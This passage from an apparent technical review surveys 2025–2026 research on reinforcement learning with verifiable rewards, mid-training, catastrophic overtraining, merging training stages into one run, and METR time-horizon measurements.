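In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with an RL version of it, using another language model to check the reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RL model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data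 ended.

They also explain how RL can improve reasoning when it rewards only correct final answers. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model's average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that on average, and flawed ones score 0.16 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

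This reply only partly answers Yue and colleagues, who had checked some solutions by hand. They looked at the GSM8K problems that the base model found hardest but still answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

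Wen and colleagues' own results also varied, with RL making less difference on two easier sets of mathematics problems and none on Minerva. Their checker counted incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a base model that skipped steps could fail even when it had solved the problem.

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, ran RL for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. The trained model reportedly solved some problems that the base model had failed even after many attempts. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the gains came on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those used in training, while performance on others levelled off.

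Some developers have made spending decisions based on this dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, describes a test on 30 problems in which the base model solved 20 within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. That may have been a sensible budget decision, but a short run can't show what a longer one would have achieved, and the team acknowledges that it never tried ProRL's method.

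### A controlled test of pre-training, mid-training and RL

It's hard to tell whether RL created an ability in an ordinary model, because researchers rarely know everything the base model saw in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2025 by generating all the training data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems, and controlled how many operations each solution needed. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

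Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On the kind of problems covered in pre-training, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result.

On longer problems, the gain from RL depended on the difficulty of the training problems. The base model solved problems with 11 to 14 operations only some of the time, even with 128 attempts, and almost never solved any with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42 points. Training on 7 to 10 operations helped little because the model could already solve those problems, as did training on 17 to 20, where it rarely earned a reward.

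The researchers next tested how much exposure to a subject the base model needs before RL. Pre-training included problems about zoos with up to 20 operations, but only the simplest problems about schools, with two operations. The underlying arithmetic was the same. RL then covered both subjects equally, at every length.

When school problems made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or were absent, RL failed to teach the model the longer ones. At 1%, RL worked even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

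The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In a separate experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of lengths, and the model then improved on school problems even when RL used only zoo problems. One percent of this training set is still 100 million tokens, far more than a handful of examples.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. In RL, the model made six attempts at each problem, with up to 2,048 tokens per attempt, so one problem used as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

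On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. When compute was split between mid-training and RL, spending 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% was best for the harder ones.

RL alone beat the combinations of mid-training and RL in one case, pass@128 on the hardest problems with larger amounts of compute. A combination still had the highest pass@1. Mid-training therefore seems to be an efficient way to prepare a model for RL, but enough RL can sometimes make up for its absence. The models were tiny and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the best split between mid-training and RL could be very different for a large model.

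### Results from 2026

Qu looked more closely at what a base model needs before RL can teach it to combine skills. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451.

Qu first trained small models to do each operation separately, then gave some of them worked examples of combinations before RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

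| Worked examples of combinations | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Without examples of combinations, the model could do each operation perfectly but learned nothing from RL. With 100 examples, RL raised even pass@64 substantially.

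One of Google's Gemma models also failed every test problem in 64 attempts before RL, but RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6% without any examples of combinations. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. A few rare successes may therefore be enough for RL to build on, and a score of zero on a separate test doesn't prove that the model had no such successes.

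Long RL runs can also produce new methods. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then ran RL on strings whose step-by-step solutions often exceeded a 256-token limit. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts, but the RL model could solve some within 16 attempts.

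The model had learned to merge several steps into one. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed much of the change. The researchers got a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits.

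This is good evidence that RL can assemble a method that the base model practically never uses. But the hard problems were hard mainly because of the token limit, and the base model already knew the individual steps. The shortcuts also did not develop nearly as well when the pre-training data contained a similar number of simplifying steps but fewer in unbroken sequences.

Agentic tasks may leave more room for new combinations, since each action can depend on the result of the last. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

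On 100 of these questions, the base model averaged 36.3% on the first attempt and the RL model 33.5%. After 64 attempts, the RL model had solved 81 questions and the base model 77. This reverses the usual pattern, but the evidence is weak. Only the RL model solved five of the questions, and only the base model solved one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if both outcomes were equally likely.

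The comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives firmer evidence. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73 questions. The RL model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine that the fine-tuned model missed.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in search agents, where the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is too few to show whether training created a new ability, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models.

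Other 2026 results show that the starting point and the training method affect the outcome:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pre-trained model, which improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL mainly made the model more reliable.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed what RL optimises. The resulting model solved every problem that the base model and a standard RL model could solve, plus three more.
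- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) blames falling pass@256 on overtraining. It found that RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these may have been bad luck, however, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Physics problems provide evidence that RL instead brings out existing abilities. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on problems in which a change in physical conditions makes a familiar formula wrong. RL raised a 9-billion-parameter model to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash on these problems, but it rarely helped with the types the base model had never solved in 64 attempts.

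### Why both descriptions can be right

Any language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so a base model could in principle produce any correct solution. The practical question is whether it would do so in a feasible number of attempts.

Making existing skills more reliable can be enough to change what a model can do in practice. If RL raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. RL has only improved steps the model could already do, but users now have a model that can complete a task it almost always failed before.

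This may be why Zhai and colleagues describe their RL model as having a wider range of abilities, yet find that it gained that range by favouring strategies the base model already used. It is also a reason to expect that RL will appear to create more new abilities on long tasks than on short mathematics problems.

The evidence suggests that RL can do both, depending on the task, the base model and the training. On tasks that resemble much of the pre-training data, RL mostly makes a model more reliable and can narrow the range of problems it solves. RL is more likely to add abilities when a task is somewhat beyond the base model, but the model already has the necessary skills and succeeds in at least a few attempts. Some of these abilities appear only after long training. Most of the experiments used fairly small models and far less RL than frontier companies use, so they can't show how often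 RL adds abilities to frontier models.

### What this means for investment in pre-training

Zhai and colleagues point out that if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what RL can achieve, so developers should put more effort into pre-training and data quality. RL would still be useful, because users need a correct answer on the first attempt and often can't tell which of 256 answers is right. There would also be much room for improvement, since in Yue and colleagues' tests of six RL methods, the RL models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

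If RL creates abilities, a company could keep extending what its models can do without improving its base model, and should spend more on RL tasks and on ways to explore new solutions. Wen and colleagues argue that scaling RL could become as important as scaling pre-training was, especially as developers run short of new text.

On the conditional view, the best investment depends on why the base model fails. Qu's framework suggests different remedies:

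| What the base model can do | What RL is likely to add | Where to spend next |
|---|---|---|
| It solves the whole problem occasionally | Reliability | RL |
| It has each skill but almost never combines them correctly | New combinations, once some attempts succeed | Worked examples or easier problems, then RL |
| It lacks a necessary skill | Little | Pre-training or mid-training |

A developer can get some idea of which case applies by measuring pass@k before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after RL too. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on its first try but solves at least once in many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

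A small gain from RL doesn't necessarily mean a developer should have spent less on pre-training. When Zhang and colleagues put more difficult problems into pre-training, RL eventually added less, but the final model still got better.

Investment in pre-training can also go into the data rather than a larger model. In the physics tests, a model with three times as many parameters never solved five types of problem, three of which the smaller model had also missed. Zhang and colleagues suggest covering the basic skills of each subject in the pre-training data, at around 1% of the total, and using RL to combine those skills.

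## Can the training stages be merged?

RL works best when earlier training has given a model the skills a task needs, so developers have to plan the stages together. Some researchers want to replace the stages with one continuous run in which the mix of data changes over time. Small experiments suggest that overlapping the stages helps a model keep what it learned earlier, and sometimes makes it more accurate. But no developer has publicly shown this at frontier scale, and even the most complete attempt to merge the stages so far began RL only after pre-training had ended.

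### How mid-training affects RL

Mid-training already blurs the boundary between pre-training and post-training, because its data increasingly include instructions and long worked solutions. The choice of data can determine whether RL works. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL on mathematics problems with two 3-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Qwen improved a lot, but Llama barely improved overall and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's answers began with a final result and then repeated the same text until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

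The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training before RL, using a different dataset each time. One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, made RL much more effective. Another, FineMath-4plus, hardly helped, and the model still repeated itself. Adding long worked solutions improved the results further but made RL unstable: scores dropped suddenly and answers became much longer. Raising the limit on answer length in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens largely fixed this.

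They also compared copies of the model after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The copies at 70 and 100 billion scored about the same before RL, but the one at 100 billion did better after it. A developer who tested the model only before RL would have stopped mid-training too early.

After a longer mid-training run of 220 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model roughly matched Qwen after RL. Part of this gain may be distillation, because some of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Some of the question-and-answer data also came from the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone on harder problems.

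### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning harder

A better base model doesn't always give a better final model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It was only about as good as a copy trained on half as much text.

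Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They think long pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its parameters. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of small models, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Early on, a model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pre-training helps. Eventually the sensitivity grows faster, and more pre-training leaves the model worse after the later change.

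There is little evidence that this affects large models. OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. The researchers did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model used only about 170 tokens per parameter. The researchers also did not test RL.

How pre-training ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measured how much a small random change to the parameters altered a model's predictions. In two models whose learning rate had been constant for most of pre-training, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then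 rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to do more damage at that point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove cause. The falling learning rate also can't easily explain all of Springer and colleagues' results, because their small models all ended pre-training with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. But if the explanation is even partly right, it supports merging the stages. Developers lower the learning rate to finish a base model as if no more training would follow. In a continuous run, they could delay that step until most of the training was done.

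For developers who keep separate stages, Rofin and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. In their tests, lower rates did less damage to models' general abilities, even when the models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well.

### Using an RL-trained model to improve the next base model

Training normally runs in one direction, from the base model to the RL-trained model. In *ReMiT*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) also send information back, using an existing RL-trained model to set how much each token counts in a new model's mid-training.

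For each token in the text, they compare the probabilities that the two models give to it:

gap = ln(RL model's probability) − ln(new model's probability)

They subtract the average gap for the passage, which gives a centred gap g, and convert it into a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^−g), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

Suppose the next word is "Therefore", and that the new model gives it a probability of 0.05 and the RL model gives it 0.20. The gap is 1.39. If the average gap in the passage is 0.20, g is 1.19 and the formula gives a weight of 1.53, which the limit reduces to 1.2. If both models give a token the same probability, its g is −0.20 and its weight is 0.90. Huang and colleagues found that the largest gaps often came at words such as "Therefore", "So" and "Adding", which mark a step in an argument.

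They tested the method on three families of open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens of mid-training for each. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Model | Ordinary mid-training | ReMiT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| Youtu-LLM-2B | 36.8% | 38.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 41.1% | 43.0% |

The advantage lasted through post-training. When the researchers trained the improved OLMo model with RL and used the resulting model to guide a second round of mid-training, scores rose again. Ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to copy all of the RL model's token probabilities, also worked well at first, but its advantage faded during post-training.

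The comparison gave each method the same number of tokens, but not the same compute. Running the RL model on every token adds about 2N operations to the usual 6N, or a third more if the two models are the same size. The extra compute is easily worth it for OLMo-1B, since ReMiT reached the ordinary method's performance six times faster. It is less clear whether it is worth it for the other two models, which gained under 2 points each.

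### RL on ordinary text

Other researchers have tried to use RL itself before post-training. This is attractive because developers would not have to write problems with checkable solutions. The next token in ordinary text is always known, so it can serve as the answer.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a Microsoft project, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model reason in writing about the next token before predicting it, and reward it if the prediction is correct. They report better next-token accuracy, which kept rising with more training compute, and a better starting point for later RL. The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the method beats ordinary training with the same compute.

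NVIDIA's *RLP* (2025) also has the model reason before predicting, but gives more frequent rewards. These are based on how well the model predicts the continuation and require no separate checker. The method works on any text, including web pages and academic papers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment instead of a single token, sometimes with the text on both sides visible. The reward is based on comparing the prediction with the real segment.

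The main obstacle is compute. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Dong and colleagues' method as a baseline and found that the model wrote an average of 872 tokens to predict one. Eight attempts at each prediction would take about 7,000 tokens. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8N operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model, compared with 6N for ordinary training. Learning from one token this way therefore takes roughly 9,000 times as much compute as ordinary training.

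Tian and colleagues try to reduce the compute this requires. They use RL on only a small share of tokens, moving from easy ones to hard ones, and ordinary next-token prediction on the rest. The model gets a point for predicting the correct token and a smaller reward for keeping its reasoning close to a target length, which falls from 800 tokens to 160 during training.

Their models used about 187 tokens per prediction, which by the same calculation is still about 2,000 times the compute of ordinary training. These are the results for mathematical text, with 14-billion-parameter models:

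| Model | Next-token accuracy | Mathematics score after later RL |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement Mid-Training, from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Reinforcement Mid-Training, from Qwen3-14B | 59.1% | 64.3% |

The improvement over Qwen3-14B is large, but it's hard to tell how much of it came from RL. Tian and colleagues trained their models for ten passes over 4,051 mathematical examples, while the plain models in the table had no such training. When they removed ordinary next-token prediction from the method, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 42.4%. The missing comparison is with a model trained on the same examples by next-token prediction alone, ideally with the same total compute.

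The names of these methods are also misleading, because neither experiment tested RL on a model that was still learning basic language. Tian and colleagues point out that Reinforcement Pre-Training began with a model that could already follow instructions and reason, and their own starting models could too.

### How RL can use the same rule as pre-training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, rewrite RL to use the same training rule as pre-training, then vary the mix of data. Pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning already share this rule, which raises the log-probability of the training text, but RL has no fixed text to imitate.

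*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by some of the same researchers, provides the link. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Standard RL with a pass-or-fail reward optimizes the average of p across questions. The newer method optimizes the average of ln p, so raising p from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%.

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase it fastest. The derivation takes four steps:

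1. The chance of success, p, is the sum of π(y) over all the correct answers.
2. By the ordinary rule for logarithms, the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p.
3. By the same rule, the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y).
4. Putting these together, the gradient of ln p is the sum, over all correct answers, of (π(y) / p) × the gradient of ln π(y).

The fraction π(y) / p is the probability of getting answer y after sampling from the model and throwing away every wrong answer. So the last line describes ordinary likelihood training on the model's own correct answers. This differs from supervised fine-tuning only in that the model generates the answers itself and has to keep generating new ones as it changes.

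In practice, the training program estimates p from a group of samples and gives each correct answer a weight of 1/p. If the model answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right, the estimate of p is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 4 and each wrong one gets 0. Averaged over the 16 samples, each correct answer contributes 4/16, or a quarter. This is the same update as fine-tuning on those four answers with equal weight.

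| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight on each correct answer | Total weight for the question | Total weight in standard RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

The last column is for REINFORCE, the simplest form of RL, which gives every correct answer a weight of 1. It also amounts to likelihood training on correct answers, but it gives most of its weight to questions the model already answers well.

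Wrong answers have no direct effect, but they still become less likely because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Many RL methods also subtract the group's average reward, which here would give weights of 3 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Song and colleagues show that, on average, the parameters change in the same direction with or without this subtraction, as long as the current model generated the answers. If an older copy generated them, the update is still valid likelihood training, but it no longer exactly matches RL.

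Once every stage uses the same rule, the whole of training has a single formula:

loss = λ₁ × (pre-training loss) + λ₂ × (mid-training loss) + λ₃ × (fine-tuning loss) + λ₄ × (RL loss)

Each λ is the share of one kind of data at a given moment, and the shares add up to 1. Conventional staged training is the special case in which one share is 1 and the others are 0, with a sudden switch at each boundary between stages. Song and colleagues call the general case unified training, since different kinds of data can be used at the same time and their shares can change gradually.

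The derivation is sound, but the stages differ more than the paper's title suggests. A developer still has to generate and check the RL answers, which is most of what makes RL expensive and difficult.

### Testing a merged run on a small model

Song and colleagues first trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using 20 billion tokens of pre-training text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles as mid-training data. The puzzles give clues about which floor people live on, such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella". They then trained the models with RL on puzzles that combined familiar clues in new ways, for example by referring to the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

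Here is how the staged runs compare with one of the unified runs:

| Part of training | Staged | Unified |
|---|---|---|
| First 30,000 updates | Pre-training text | Pre-training text |
| Next 8,147 updates | Pre-training text | Two-thirds pre-training text, one-third puzzle solutions |
| Separate mid-training | Puzzle solutions, for one to four passes | None |
| RL, per update | 512 of the model's own answers | 512 of the model's own answers and 32 puzzle solutions |

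The best staged setup got 24.5% of answers right on new puzzles with 8 or 9 people, and 16.9% on a harder version with 10 or 11. The best unified setups did better on both, and also on puzzles with 12 people, a size none of the models had trained on. However, the researchers tried 25 unified mixtures with puzzle solutions in both phases and only 6 staged setups. Picking the best of 25 gives more room for luck, although they averaged two RL runs for each setup.

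They also compared models at the same total compute, counting every stage. On the 8-to-11-person puzzles, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, while staged training was more accurate in between. The paper is inconsistent about coverage (here pass@16). The main text says staged training made better use of compute, but an appendix on the same runs says unified training did at small and large budgets. Both say unified training was better on the 12-person puzzles at almost every budget.

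The clearest difference was in how much the models forgot. Before RL, Song and colleagues measured loss on held-out pre-training text and the average score on five general benchmarks:

| Training before RL | Loss | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.54 | 42.4% |
| Unified, with the most puzzle data | 2.54 | 42.0% |
| Staged, setup that forgot least | 4.14 | 38.5% |
| Staged, setup that did best after RL | 12.36 | 35.1% |

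This staged model had almost completely lost its ability to predict ordinary text. Its loss of 12.36 is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving each of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

Few developers would train a general model only on puzzles, so the comparison is less favourable to unified training than it looks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, kept 5% to 10% general web text in their mid-training mix. The experiment shows that switching abruptly to narrow data is harmful, but a staged run with more varied mid-training might have avoided most of the damage.

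Accuracy before RL was again a poor predictor of accuracy after it. The staged setup that scored highest before RL rose from 2.1% to only 12.2%, while the one that reached 24.5% had started at 1.9%. No unified model started above 1.3%.

Song and colleagues also tested whether using a single formula matters. As an alternative, they averaged the RL loss and the mid-training loss separately, then added the two averages with a fixed weight. This often worked better than the single formula on the 10- and 11-person puzzles, though the best weight varied. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from mixing the data, which developers can do without adopting a single algorithm.

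### Testing on a larger model

The second set of experiments used a model with 0.76 billion parameters, which the researchers had already trained in conventional stages on 355 billion tokens of pre-training and 18 billion of mid-training. They mixed only the RL phase, combining RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems with training on a varied mid-training collection of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning, which supplied up to 5% of the training tokens. The staged model was trained on that collection first and then with RL alone.

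| Measure | Staged | RL with no mixing | 0.5% mixed in | 5% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pass@1 | 24.2% | 24.8% | 24.3% | 23.9% |
| Mathematics, pass@32 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 53.0% | 50.2% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Coding, pass@1 | 20.6% | 20.3% | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Change in held-out loss | +0.047 | +0.074 | −0.087 | −0.147 |
| Coding, pass@1 after later RL on coding | 26.4% | – | 27.0% | 28.8% |

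Mixing made almost no difference to mathematics. It greatly improved the science score and reduced loss on held-out mid-training text, while the staged model's loss on that text rose. However, it lowered coding accuracy. Starting the mixing at 2% and reducing it to zero halfway through RL recovered some of the coding accuracy, which reached 18.9%, and kept most of the gain in science. Surprisingly, removing the main sources of code from the mixture also helped.

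Song and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they tested at three strengths. None matched the combination of mathematical ability and general knowledge that came from mixing, and the strongest penalty made the model much worse at mathematics.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for merging. All the models went through the same further RL on coding problems, with no mixing. The unified models started behind the staged model but finished ahead. The gain at 0.5% is too small to mean much, but the model trained with 5% did best on both coding tests. The researchers left out the model with no mixing, so differences between the two training programs could explain part of the gain. In a separate test on questions from subjects such as physics and history, two unified models also started with lower accuracy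 and finished with higher accuracy.

These runs were matched on the number of updates but not on compute. Song and colleagues also found no mixture that was best for everything and no scaling law for choosing one. Most runs used RL on one task at a time, whereas a commercial model has to learn many tasks, possibly at different rates. Song and colleagues expect that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage.

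### Reasons to keep the stages

One reason is organisational. Pre-training repeats the same calculation on fixed text, and a team can specialise in keeping it fast and stable. RL also needs machines that generate answers, run software and score the results, and a single attempt at a task can take over an hour. A merged run has to coordinate all of this from the moment RL begins, and a fault in one part could delay the rest.

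Song and colleagues' system suggests that the hardware problem is manageable on a small scale. Some processors generated answers and put them in a shared store, while others trained on whatever was available, so neither group had to wait. In the data Song and colleagues inspected, the answers came from copies of the model that were 12 to 44 updates old. It is unclear how well this would work for much longer tasks, where the model may change a lot before an attempt finishes.

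Stages also let a company reuse one expensive base model, as DeepSeek did for V3 and R1. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens, then trained three versions of it on different kinds of worked solution, using only 20 billion tokens for each. If RL and specialised data were mixed in early on, each product would need its own long run. Even the small unified models shared their first 30,000 updates, to reduce the compute needed to compare mixtures.

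Separate stages also make mistakes easier to find. If RL goes wrong, a developer can return to the saved base model, change the reward and try again. In a merged run, a poor result could come from the text, the reward, or the proportions or timing of the two, and the developer may have to repeat more of the training to find the cause. A clear boundary between stages also gives developers a fixed point for measuring pre-training loss.

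A weakness of this argument is that tests between stages can mislead, as Wang and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both found. A developer who optimises each stage separately can end up with a worse final model. But developers may be able to avoid this by running a short trial of the later stages before choosing a base model, which doesn't require merging the stages.

The strongest reason for caution is the lack of evidence at scale. The 0.76-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 × 10^21 operations to train before RL, roughly 1,500 times fewer than PaLM in 2022. Song and colleagues merged mid-training with the stages on either side of it, but they never mixed RL into pre-training. A model that can't yet solve any problems produces no correct answers to learn from, so early RL would mostly waste compute.

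Developers can get some of the benefit of merging the stages while keeping them separate, by including a little earlier data in later training. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, mixing pre-training text into RL to stop the model from getting worse on public benchmarks. In the newer experiments, earlier data making up 0.5% of tokens raised the science score by 12 points over RL alone, which suggests that small amounts can be enough. But the same 0.5% lowered coding accuracy by 4 points, so the data needs to be chosen carefully.

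## Does continued progress require a different kind of learning?

Merging the stages would only rearrange the present pipeline, but some researchers think part of it has to be replaced. Their arguments often conflate three claims: that the pipeline has stopped producing progress, that it wastes data and compute, and that it can never produce some particular ability. Progress clearly hasn't stopped. There are good reasons to think models learn much less efficiently than people, but nobody has shown that this prevents them from acquiring any particular ability. The ability most likely to require a different kind of learning is learning on the job, because a released model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

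### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert takes to do the task, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. If h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when b is 1 and half an hour when b is 0.5.

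Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have led to a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

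The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

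Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

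This and the fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss during 2026 are still strong evidence against the claim that the pipeline has stopped working. The evidence is weaker for work that a program can't check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL easy to apply.

### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

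Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers".

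Sutskever's premise is that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, because human vision and movement had millions of years to develop. It can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well, because these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. He has ideas about what it is, but won't discuss them publicly.

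He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also suspects that companies design RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, often without meaning to. This could explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

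Some of what Sutskever says is only about efficiency. A value function would estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. This would give the model more feedback than a single score at the end, but he says developers can do the same things without a value function, just more slowly.

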